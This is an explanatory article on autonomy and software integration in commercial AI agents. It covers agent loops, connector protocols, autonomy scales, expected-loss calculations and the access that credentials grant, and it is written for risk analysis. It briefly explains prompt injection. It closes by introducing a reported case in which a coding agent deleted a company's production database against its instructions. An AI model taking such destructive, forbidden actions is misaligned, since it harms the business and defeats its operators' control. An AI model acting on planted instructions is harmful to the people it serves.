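# Autonomy and software integration in commercial AI agents, and the risks they create for businesses

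## What an AI agent is and how it acts through other software

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions through software to reach a goal. The model, like those used in ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into searches, emails, payments and changes to records. Businesses began deploying agents in growing numbers in late 2023, after OpenAI gave developers a standard way for a model to request a function in outside software. The term "AI agent" has no generally agreed definition, and vendors apply it to anything from a drafting assistant to a system that works for weeks with little supervision.

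Much of the risk an agent creates for a business depends on its autonomy and its integration. Autonomy is how much the agent may do before a person checks its work. Integration is its connection to other software that it can read from or change. A commercial agent usually involves two parties. The provider supplies the model or the agent product, and the deployer is the business that gives the agent a task, access and credentials.

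### One pass through the loop

In a hypothetical example, a retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests, and a customer emails to say that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back. A program around the model, called a harness, gathers the material for the model's first turn: the retailer's instructions (settle refund requests according to the returns policy), the customer's email and a list of tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that looks up an order or issues a payment. For each tool, the list includes a short description in ordinary language and the required format for requests.

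The model then writes a text request that names a tool and fills in the details, in this case the order number. It cannot open the order database itself, so the harness reads the request and calls the order system. The call includes a credential, which is a password, key or temporary token that proves the caller has permission. Products differ in where they store the credential. *Autopilots* (Baeke, 2026), a developer's account of building a document-reading agent on Microsoft's cloud, describes agents that hold no secrets of their own. A shared template for each kind of agent obtains the tokens for them. Under any of these arrangements, the order system checks the credential but has no access to the reasoning that led to the call.

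The order system returns the order details. The harness adds them to the text the model has already seen, and the model runs again with this longer context. Over the next few passes, it may look up the returns policy, issue the payment, then write to the customer and leave a note in her record. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of a tool request, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps or spending. The model receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's words in one stream of text, so an outsider can plant text there that the agent treats as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection.

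The same mistake can have different results in a chatbot and an agent. Suppose the model misreads the order and concludes that the customer should get $500 instead of $50. A chatbot would show the wrong figure to a clerk, who could still ignore it. An agent would put the figure into a payment request, and the payment would go through unless something between the model and the payment system stopped it. The natural place for a check is therefore between the model's request and the harness's call. The check can be a rule in the harness or a person who must approve the payment.

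Ordinary automation also acts without a person, and companies have used it for decades. A fixed script might refund any order under $100 that is returned within 30 days, and an engineer can read that script and list every action it could take. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so two customers with similar complaints may set off different sequences, and nobody can list all the possible sequences beforehand. Companies want this flexibility because a script fails on cases its programmer did not foresee, such as a customer who returned half of a bundle and paid with a gift card. But testing an agent on a thousand past requests covers only the sequences it chose in those tests. Many commercial products combine the two methods, using a fixed sequence of stages and a model that makes choices within some of them.

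### How agents connect to other software

A connector is software that links an agent to another system by exposing the system's functions to the agent as tools. Most business software already has an application programming interface, a set of commands through which other programs can use it. A connector typically wraps those commands in descriptions that a model can follow. Whoever builds the connector chooses which functions to include. One connector to a payment system might only search past transactions, while another to the same system might also issue refunds and change bank details, and a product catalogue would list both under the payment system's name. Some agents instead operate a website or desktop application through its screen, clicking and typing as an employee would.

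Until late 2024, developers often had to build a separate connector for each pairing of an AI product with a data source, so five AI products and twenty business systems could require a hundred connectors. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives both sides a common format. Each product and system then needs only one piece of software to support it, or twenty-five in this example. The owner of a business system runs an MCP server in front of it. The agent's harness gets a list of tools from the server, with a description of each and the expected format of a request. When the model calls a tool, the harness passes the request to the server, the server performs the action, and the result goes back into the model's context. OpenAI and Google both adopted the standard, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a foundation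 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software. By mid-2026, companies had reportedly put more than 10,000 MCP servers into production. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, counted 4.5 million MCP calls on one of its platforms within about two months of launch. Adding a server to a list can now be enough to connect an agent to another system, which used to be a project for a programming team.

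Agents can also exchange messages with other agents. Google announced a protocol for this, Agent2Agent, in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later, by which time more than 100 technology companies had declared support. Under the protocol, an agent publishes an "agent card", a short file that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another company's agent can find the card, prove its identity and send a task. For example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent could ask a supplier's agent for a quotation. Unlike a typical tool, which is ordinary software that performs a defined function, the supplier's agent may itself run on a language model, with its own instructions and access to the supplier's systems. The purchasing agent can see only the messages that the supplier's agent sends back.

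### The refund agent and its risk surface

The invented retailer's agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day, worth $50 each on average, and decides 1% of them wrongly. It reads an inbox, the order database, customer records and the company's policy documents. It can write to the payment system and the customer records, and it can send email. On these figures, it makes 20 wrong decisions a day, affecting about $1,000 of the $100,000 requested. It pays some customers who had no right to a refund, which loses the retailer money, and refuses others who were entitled to one, which leads to complaints and lost business.

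The retailer's risk surface is all the ways the agent's actions can cause loss, by accident or by attack. The attack surface is the part that an outsider can exploit. The refund agent can most obviously cause loss through payments, but it can also email one customer's address to another, or add a mistaken note to a customer record (such as "repeated false claims") that leads staff to turn away a good customer months later. Read access adds risk too, because the agent can put anything it reads into an email.

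More routes make for more risk, and so do weaker checks on each route and a longer wait before anyone notices that something has gone wrong. A rough estimate for a single route multiplies these together:

loss ≈ harmful actions per day × share that no check catches × days until someone notices × cost of each action

If nobody reviews the refund decisions and the accounts department discovers the pattern after 30 days, the agent will have made 600 wrong decisions totaling $30,000. A check that catches half of the errors would reduce the total to $15,000. Discovering the pattern after one day, with no other check, would reduce it to $1,000, provided that someone can then stop or correct the agent. The estimate treats errors as equal in size and independent, but real losses may be neither. For example, one email with the whole customer list attached could cost more than a year of mistaken refunds.

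A new connection can also make an agent more reliable. An agent that cannot see delivery records has to take the customer's word that a parcel never came, so read access to those records might well lower its error rate. A deployer has to weigh that gain against the new risk the connection creates, and the trade-off will usually look better if the connection only lets the agent read records than if it also lets the agent make changes.

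### How far businesses have gone

The best-known recent figures on adoption come from *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that also sells advice on adopting AI. The survey ran online from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary. ITPro's report on the survey said that about two in ten respondents described their organisations as scaling agents, while 47% were scaling chatbots across the enterprise. A similar share to the agent figure, about two in ten, were scaling coding agents, which write and change software.

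The shares are lower within particular departments. IDM reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. This would fit a pattern of firms using agents in only one or two departments. Respondents were reporting on their own employers, and 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, so the survey leans heavily towards large companies. "Scaling agents" also covers both firms whose agents only summarise documents and firms whose agents pay suppliers. The shares are therefore some guide to how common agents have become in big organisations, but a poor guide to how many businesses let an agent spend money or alter records without human intervention, which matters more for risk.

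Vendors' own counts are much higher and harder to interpret. Microsoft (2026) reported in a November post that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for keeping track of them. A registered agent may not be in regular use or able to change anything. The same post helps explain why companies want a register. A sales team may build its agents in Salesforce, a data team in Databricks and the programmers on Amazon's cloud, and each platform has its own console and records.

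Microsoft also sells an agent for office workers, Copilot Autopilot. Microsoft (2026) first presented it in June as Scout, the first of a class of always-on agents that act without a new prompt each time. Microsoft had renamed it by September, according to ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Unveils New Copilot With Home, Code And Autopilot Features* (2026). On 17 November, Spataro announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026) that Autopilot was beginning to reach customers in Microsoft's early-access programme. Some customers in the United States get it first, according to *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026), from the Japanese outlet Mynavi News.

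Each Autopilot has its own identity in the company's directory, its own memory and its own tools. During set-up it reads the past 30 days of email, meetings, chats and files that its user has permission to see, but according to Mynavi News it sends and changes nothing at this stage. Afterwards it can follow a project for days or weeks, chase colleagues for replies and take on jobs that other employees give it in a group chat. It runs on Microsoft's computers, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is off. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) describes the agent finding receipts in the user's inbox, building an expense report, opening the company's expense website on a remote computer, typing in each line and checking with the user before it submits the form. These accounts come from the vendor or from coverage of the product's launch, and they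 give no error rates.

Company administrators can restrict what an Autopilot can access or cut it off, and the log records its actions under its own identity, separately from its user's. Administrators can also cap its spending, since Microsoft charges by use. An agent that reaches the cap stops its automated work and no longer watches for new events, and Mynavi News points out that a business then needs people ready to take over. Another setting determines whether the agent's actions are approved automatically.

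## Autonomy in commercial agents

The retailer could give its refund agent much more or less autonomy without changing the model, the tools or the credentials. It could require a clerk to approve every payment, require approval only for payments above $200, or leave payments unchecked until the accounts department reviews the log at the end of the month.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The "user" can be another AI agent, so by this definition an agent that must consult a second agent has less autonomy than one that consults nobody. If a business wants to know whether a person will see a mistake in time, a definition that counts only checks by people is more suitable.

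### Autonomy, capability, permission and running time

An agent's autonomy is distinct from its capability, permission and running time, although people often judge it by them. Capability is the range of tasks an agent can complete, permission is what its credentials allow it to read or change, and running time is how long it works between starting and stopping. Each can be high while autonomy is low, or the reverse.

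Suppose the retailer runs its refund agent on one of the strongest models available but requires a clerk to confirm every step, even an order lookup. The agent is highly capable but has almost no autonomy. The retailer gets little benefit from the model's skill, but if the agent proposes a $500 refund on a $50 kettle, the clerk sees the amount before the refund is paid.

The retailer could instead go back to the fixed script for cheap orders returned within 30 days, running it overnight with nobody reading its log. The script cannot understand a complaint, yet it has more autonomy than the strong model. If a programming error removed the 30-day condition, the script would refund old orders until morning. Feng and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that can use only a calculator but does large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. They describe it as having high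 autonomy and low agency, since its few tools restrict what it can do.

An agent that spends six hours drafting a supplier contract but has no permission to send it is a harder case. It makes hundreds of choices before anyone reads the draft, such as which clauses to keep and which earlier contracts to copy. None of those choices affects the supplier until an employee reviews the contract and sends it. The agent has wide autonomy in drafting and none in sending, which suggests that autonomy should be assessed for each kind of action rather than for the agent as a whole. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) does this by assigning an actor one of five levels for a given task and context, so the same agent can hold several levels at once. If the employee only skims the contract before sending it, however, the agent's choices reach the supplier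 much as they would have without her.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers ranked degrees of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that companies build for their own use, traces these rankings to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remotely controlled undersea equipment. The car industry's levels of driving automation are a later example. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues propose, each named after the role left to the user. The table applies them to the refund agent.

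| Level | User's role | How the refund agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk handles the case and asks the agent to find an order or draft a reply. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over any part of it. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the clerk's judgement, for example on whether a regular customer deserves an exception. |
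| 4 | Approver | The agent settles the case and stops only if it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs approval, such as a payment above $200. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent settles every case. The clerk can read the log and switch the agent off. |

A level 3 agent might ask the clerk what remedy would be fair, whereas a level 4 agent chooses the remedy and asks the clerk for a yes or no. It is easier to say yes without thinking than to answer an open question, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4. Another is that the agent may not recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

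The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, presents several scales. On one of them, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", where the AI contributes only when a person calls on it. On the scale in the table, the person is the consultant and the agent leads the work. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim that its product operates at level 3 unless the vendor also names the scale.

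An agent's level of autonomy is also difficult to measure. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding more user involvement each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5. But this procedure finds the least help an agent needs, which is close to a measure of capability, and Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A highly capable refund agent would score at level 5 even if the retailer required a clerk to approve every payment. To find the level at which an agent operates in practice, a business would have to look at the agent's settings and at what staff do.

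### From copilot to closed-loop controller

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It groups them into four ascending levels, based on the tools an agent may use and the checks it must pass. Suppose an online shop's checkout slows down after a software update. A copilot can search the records and summarise recent changes. An analyst can also run diagnostic queries and rank the likely causes, but it still changes nothing. A planner-executor can draft a fix, such as reversing the update, and carry it out through a few approved tools once the fix passes the required checks. A closed-loop controller watches the service continuously, applies fixes within a narrow range and confirms that they worked.

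The typical failures change as autonomy increases. When a copilot fails, it mostly wastes people's time or gives unsupported advice. An analyst may produce a coherent explanation that has little connection to the system it is investigating, and an engineer who believes it will fix the wrong thing. The main danger with a planner-executor is an unsafe change. For example, a fix may pass every check against an outdated stored description of the network, and the attempt to reverse it may then fail. A closed-loop controller can make such changes repeatedly, so Bilal and colleagues recommend judging it by the system's stability over a long period rather than by how it handles one incident.

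They summarise the pattern in a design rule, "autonomy raises failure severity", which they describe as qualitative rather than measured. Their ladder also cannot isolate the effect of autonomy, because an agent that moves from analyst to planner-executor gains write access as well as more freedom from supervision. An agent without write access can do little direct damage, even if people rarely check it. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem in their example by keeping the model and tools fixed and varying only the user's role.

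There is little published evidence on systems with higher levels of autonomy. Of the 185 sources that Bilal and colleagues analysed, 13 evaluated a working system: one copilot, seven analysts and five planner-executors. None demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance. Four of the five planner-executors ran in controlled settings, and no evaluation covered the whole process of proposing a change, verifying it independently, executing it and reversing it if it went wrong. Companies may be running systems with greater autonomy that they haven't described publicly, so the count is a better guide to what researchers have tested than to what businesses use.

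### How much autonomy users grant

An agent's autonomy level describes how a developer or deployer has set it up, but users may supervise it more or less closely than the design assumes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined this using two sets of data. One came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company can follow whole sessions. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the service that other companies use to build agents on Claude. Anthropic could not reliably link those calls into sessions, so it examined each one separately. Privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified the calls.

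Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then dipped as the number of users doubled, and the newsletter Latent Space describes a rebound with the release of the Opus 4.6 model.

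The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that greater capability was not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work. Anthropic also infers that current models could handle more autonomy than people give them, partly by comparing these turns with a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. In that test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is weak support, as Anthropic partly concedes, because METR's figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs. A business would also want to know what happened in the failed attempts.

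Approval settings reflect autonomy, as defined here, more closely than turn length, which measures running time. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some of the increase may reflect users discovering the setting.

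Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, because a user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But interruptions are an imperfect measure of how closely users are watching. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors users missed.

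The sample of tool calls from other companies' agents covers a wider range of uses. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67% of calls) than in the simplest tasks (87%). Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds because its manual checks found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

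About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible. The percentage depends heavily on what the agents were doing. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and a coding agent may read and edit files dozens of times in one task. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. If the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy, pays the customer, emails her and updates her record, the email makes one call in five irreversible, and every case the agent completes includes an irreversible action.

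A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when to call it finished, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each instruction led to about ten actions, rising to about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and falling to about eight when the user kept control of the details. This suggests that users can delegate the details of a task while keeping control of its purpose. The two are harder to separate in the refund agent's work, because deciding how to handle a case often means deciding whether to pay.

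A provider's data on its own users leave large gaps, many of which Anthropic acknowledges. The February data cover one company's models over a few months. They may miss checks made outside Anthropic's view, such as a manager approving payments in the accounting system, and they do not separate real actions from tests. The follow-up excludes sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity and are likely to involve the most autonomy. Neither study measures losses, so they cannot show whether people who auto-approve suffer more costly mistakes than people who do not. Anthropic still argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It may be right, but it has a commercial interest in selling agents, and neither study has the data on outcomes needed to test the claim.

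### The argument that more autonomy means more risk

The argument that autonomy creates risk has four premises: agents make errors, human checks stop some of those errors before they cause harm, more autonomy means fewer checks, and nothing else makes up for the lost checks. If all four hold, giving an agent more autonomy increases the expected loss.

Agents make errors, and long tasks give them more opportunities to do so. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, point out that errors compound over a sequence of steps and may persist between human checkpoints. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it will complete a ten-step task without error only about 90% of the time.

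Some checks stop almost no errors. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that first needs a simple approval from its user. They judge the risks to be similar if the user can enable the second agent just by clicking. A company loses very little protection when it removes an approval step that its staff always click through, even though the agent formally gains autonomy.

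By definition, more autonomy means fewer or later human checks, but automatic checks can stay in place. The retailer could let its agent pay customers without approval and still have the harness reject any refund larger than the original order. That rule would always catch the $500 refund on the $50 kettle, but it would miss a $50 refund to a customer who never returned the kettle, which takes some judgement to detect. Whether anything makes up for the lost human checks therefore depends on the kinds of error the agent makes, as well as on the model's accuracy and the size of the stakes.

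### Calculating the expected loss

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express the argument as a formula for the expected loss from one decision:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for example by approving a refund it should have refused. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. If only harm causes loss, the expected loss is the probability of harm multiplied by its average severity. If only failures cause harm, the probability of harm is the probability of failure multiplied by the probability that a failure leads to harm. Srivastava and Sah also assume that the failure rate is the same at every level of automation, which lets a company treat the model's accuracy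 and the strength of the company's checks separately.

The refund agent has a 1% error rate. Suppose each error that gets through costs the retailer $50, the average request. With no review, every error gets through, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 1 × $50, or 50 cents per request, which is $1,000 a day at 2,000 requests. If a reviewer stops 80% of the errors, the expected loss falls to 0.01 × 0.2 × $50, or 10 cents per request, which is $200 a day.

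Review therefore saves $800 a day, or 40 cents per request. If a clerk spends two minutes on each request, review pays for itself only if the clerk costs the retailer less than $12 an hour. On these figures, the retailer might sensibly let the agent settle small refunds alone and keep its clerks for the large ones. Srivastava and Sah give a higher-stakes example, in which a lender uses AI to assess 1,000 loan applications a month. They suppose that 3% of decisions fail, that each harm costs $50,000, and that human review cuts the share of failures that get through from 85% to 15%. Review then reduces the expected monthly loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000, a saving far greater than the $100,000 they allow for its cost. All these numbers are illustrative, but they show that a level of autonomy that is reasonable for refunds could be reckless for loans, even if the lender's model were just as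 accurate.

The automation level is harder to quantify than its formula suggests. Srivastava and Sah score a system on who makes the decision, how easily a person can override it and how quickly someone detects a failure, then take the highest of the three scores, on the reasoning that one weak point is enough to let harm through. But suppose the accounts department takes a month to notice wrong refunds, and the retailer scores detection at 0.9. Adding a clerk who approves each payment and stops 80% of the errors would lower the decision score from 1 to 0.5, but the overall level only from 1 to 0.9. A business would do better to estimate directly what share of errors gets through, perhaps by planting known errors and counting how many its checks catch.

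Srivastava and Sah have not tested their framework on real incidents. They estimate that a proper test would need more than 500 incidents from several industries, including at least 75 from systems with low automation. It would also need a count of the systems in use without incident. Most schemes for classifying AI incidents do not record how automated the system was when it failed.

### Whether the failure rate stays the same

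Failures may not be equally common at every level of automation, though it is convenient to assume they are. Srivastava and Sah suggest that companies might test a highly automated system more thoroughly, which would lower its failure rate, or that such a system might handle more cases and meet more unusual ones. They also discuss Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after faulty new software reactivated old code. They suggest that heavy automation may have discouraged careful testing there, in which case it made the failure more likely as well as harder to stop. The size of this effect cannot be determined from the case, because one disaster is not enough to estimate how often such disasters happen. Srivastava and Sah calculate a failure probability of about 98% by treating the actual loss as the expected loss.

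A more direct reason to expect an AI agent's failure rate to change is that pausing for a person can give the agent information as well as catch its mistakes. In Anthropic's February data, 35% of the times Claude Code stopped itself were to offer the user a choice of approaches, and another 13% were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. An agent that isn't allowed to stop has to guess in such cases. If the refund agent's error rate rose from 1% to 1.5% because it could no longer ask a clerk about unclear cases, the loss without review would be $1,500 a day instead of $1,000.

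People can also make the results worse. Feng and colleagues note that a user who does not understand complex information may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. This risk is greatest when the agent is usually right, because there are then many more correct decisions to overturn than wrong ones to fix. Out of 2,000 requests a day, the refund agent decides 1,980 correctly and 20 wrongly. A reviewer who fixes 16 of the wrong decisions but overturns 1% of the correct ones leaves 4 errors in place and adds about 20 new ones. The retailer then has about 24 wrong decisions a day instead of 20.

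Severity may also depend on autonomy, although the formula treats severity as fixed. Suppose the refund agent misreads a new policy and starts refunding a product that customers cannot return. A clerk approving payments might notice the mistake on the third request and stop the rest, limiting the loss to $100 for the first two. With nobody watching, the agent could repeat the mistake all day. Srivastava and Sah similarly warn in their discussion that agents' failures may accumulate over several actions before anyone detects them.

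### Whether better models make up for lost checks

The most common reply to the argument is that people can safely check models less as the models improve. The formula gives the improvement needed to remove a check without increasing losses. If the refund agent's error rate fell from 1% to 0.2%, the retailer could remove a review that stops 80% of errors and still lose only $200 a day. To replace a check that stops half of all errors, the error rate would have to halve, while replacing one that stops 95% would require it to fall to one-twentieth of its original level.

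Anthropic reports that when its own staff used Claude Code, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Results can therefore improve with less supervision, at least in software, where people can often test the output before they use it. But Anthropic does not report what the remaining errors cost. It also notes that mistakes in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort to find.

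At best, the reply shows that the risk need not rise above its old level. With both the better model and the old review, the retailer would lose $40 a day, so removing the review still costs it $160 a day. That may be worthwhile if the clerks cost more. The reply also assumes that the agent keeps doing the same work, but companies tend to give better tools harder jobs. In Anthropic's follow-up study, the estimated value of the average Claude Code session, based roughly on what freelancers would charge, rose by 27% in about six months. If the retailer then let the agent handle refunds averaging $250 because the model was better, the loss without review would return to $1,000 a day.

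An agent can also produce more work than people can check. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude produced more code. A company can then hire more reviewers, slow the agent down or leave some of the work unreviewed. If the refund agent kept its original error rate but received 4,000 requests a day, and the clerks could review only 2,000, the retailer would lose $200 on the reviewed half and $1,000 on the unreviewed half. The total would be six times the earlier loss on twice as many requests, even though nobody had changed the agent's settings.

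## Integration and what an agent can reach

Taking a clerk out of the refund process lets more of the agent's mistakes through. The damage each mistake can do depends on the agent's reach, which is everything its credentials allow it to read or change, whether or not anyone intended that access.

### Task, instructions and credentials

An agent's reach is everything its credentials allow it to do, though people often confuse it with the agent's task or instructions. When the customer with the cracked kettle writes in, the refund agent's task is to settle one request for $50. Its instructions apply to every request, and might be to follow the returns policy and never refund more than the order cost. Its credentials probably allow more than that. The payment system may accept the agent's token for a payment of any size to any customer, or for a change to a customer's bank details, even if the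 returns policy forbids it.

The model can fail to follow an instruction, but the payment system enforces a token's limits whatever the model writes. If only the instructions forbid overpayment, a $500 refund on the $50 kettle goes through even though it breaks the retailer's rules. If the token covers payments only up to $200, the payment system refuses the refund. A rule in the harness would also stop the refund, but only if the agent cannot reach the payment system another way.

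What an agent can reach depends on its tools as well as its credentials. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) calls the set of actions an agent can take its "action space" and treats this as separate from autonomy. In one of Stein's examples, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive in three ways: with a dedicated tool, with a browser tool and the user's login details, or with a tool that runs code and an access token. The last two require a credential, but an agent that can run any command on a computer can also search the files there and use any credentials it finds, including some that nobody meant to give it.

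### How agents get their access

An access token is a string of characters that a program sends with each request as a credential. The receiving system often cannot determine whether an employee, a script or an agent sent the request, and anyone who steals the token gets the same access. Tokens differ in how long they last and how much they cover. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's article for the hosting company Railway, lists four kinds of access to the company's systems. An account token covers everything in a customer's account, a workspace token covers a single workspace, and a project token covers one project or one environment within it, such as the copy that developers use for testing. The fourth kind uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an outside application particular permissions without giving it a password.

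An agent can also inherit the permissions of the person it works for, as Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot does during set-up. It cannot open anything its user could not, but employees often have access they seldom use. A finance manager might look at the payroll files twice a year, while an agent with her permissions could come across them in any search and quote them in an email.

An agent that serves a whole department often has a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The refund agent would probably use one, since it works on every customer's case. The account needs enough access for every case the agent might handle, which is far more than any one case requires. It can also give people access indirectly, since a new clerk without permission to look up home addresses might get a customer's address by asking the agent.

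Access also tends to build up. Someone approves each addition for a good reason, but nobody decides whether the agent should have all of it at once. Suppose the retailer connects the refund agent to a supplier's portal in December, so that the agent can check whether the supplier will pay for faulty kettles and can file claims. By February the retailer no longer needs the connection, but nobody removes it, because removing it might break something and leaving it causes no visible trouble. Businesses have long had the same problem with employees who change departments and keep their old permissions.

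### Counting the routes

An agent can carry a mistake or a malicious message from any system it reads to any system it changes. If it reads from r systems and writes to w, there are up to r × w routes between them.

The refund agent reads four systems (the inbox, the order database, the customer records and the policy documents) and writes to three (the payment system, the customer records and email). That makes 4 × 3, or 12, routes by which an error could spread. A wrong entry in the order database, for example, could lead to a wrong payment, a wrong note in a customer's record or a wrong email. Adding the supplier portal, which the agent can both read and change, raises the total to 5 × 4, or 20.

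Connecting the portal added eight routes: three from the portal to the systems the agent could already change, four to the portal from the systems it could already read, and one from the portal back to itself. If an agent can already read r systems and change w, connecting another that it can both read and change adds r + w + 1 routes, so each such connection adds more than the one before. A read-only connection to the portal would have added only three, for a total of 15. An agent that could read and change every system it used would have 100 routes with ten systems and 400 with twenty. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) reduced the work of connecting systems but did not slow the growth in routes.

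The count doesn't show how likely an error is to travel along each possible route. The route from the policy documents to the customer records poses little risk because staff write the documents and can correct a bad note. The route from the inbox to the payment system lets text from strangers influence where money goes, and closing it might protect the retailer more than closing five others. The count also treats a web browser as one system, although a browser can open millions of sites. It leaves out delayed effects too. The agent both reads and writes customer records, so a false note it makes in March could lead it to refuse a refund in June. The count works best for comparing one agent before and after a change.

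### What published tools let agents do

Businesses rarely publish what their agents can reach, but developers publish many of the tools agents use. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. They came from public MCP servers on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and on Smithery, a directory of such servers. Stein began with 73,338 possible servers and removed duplicates and any that no GitHub user had starred. Stein then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to filter out documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers.

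The same model sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's label 81% of the time. Each category's share is very different when Stein weights the tools by downloads.

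| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period. Among servers from registered companies, such as PayPal and Google, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Coding agents also help write the servers. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. If developers accept an agent's choice of which functions to expose, that agent partly determines what other agents can reach.

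The download figures are a rough guide to use. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records, and a download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent called it. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with one tool that reads and nine that act counts as 90% action even if agents only use it to read. The data leave out the ready-made connectors inside products such as Claude, which an ordinary business is more likely to use, and Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The rise is large enough, and steep enough among established companies, that its direction is probably right, but the 65% is not an estimate of how often business agents change things.

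Stein estimated the stakes of each tool by matching it to an occupation and using an American survey in which workers reported how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools support occupations with medium stakes, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with more action tools than its high stakes would predict. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and Stein sees a trend towards cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse. Other servers handle medication management, tax filing, drone navigation and legal documents. Even in these fields, the tools tend to do the less consequential work. For example, a medical tool might process images but not authorise a prescription.

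These ratings describe the occupation, not the harm a particular tool could cause. A tool for administering computer systems may get a medium rating even if it can erase a company's records.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, which use it for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. A coding agent deleted the company's main database on 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Crane, wrote the fullest account about 30 hours later in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

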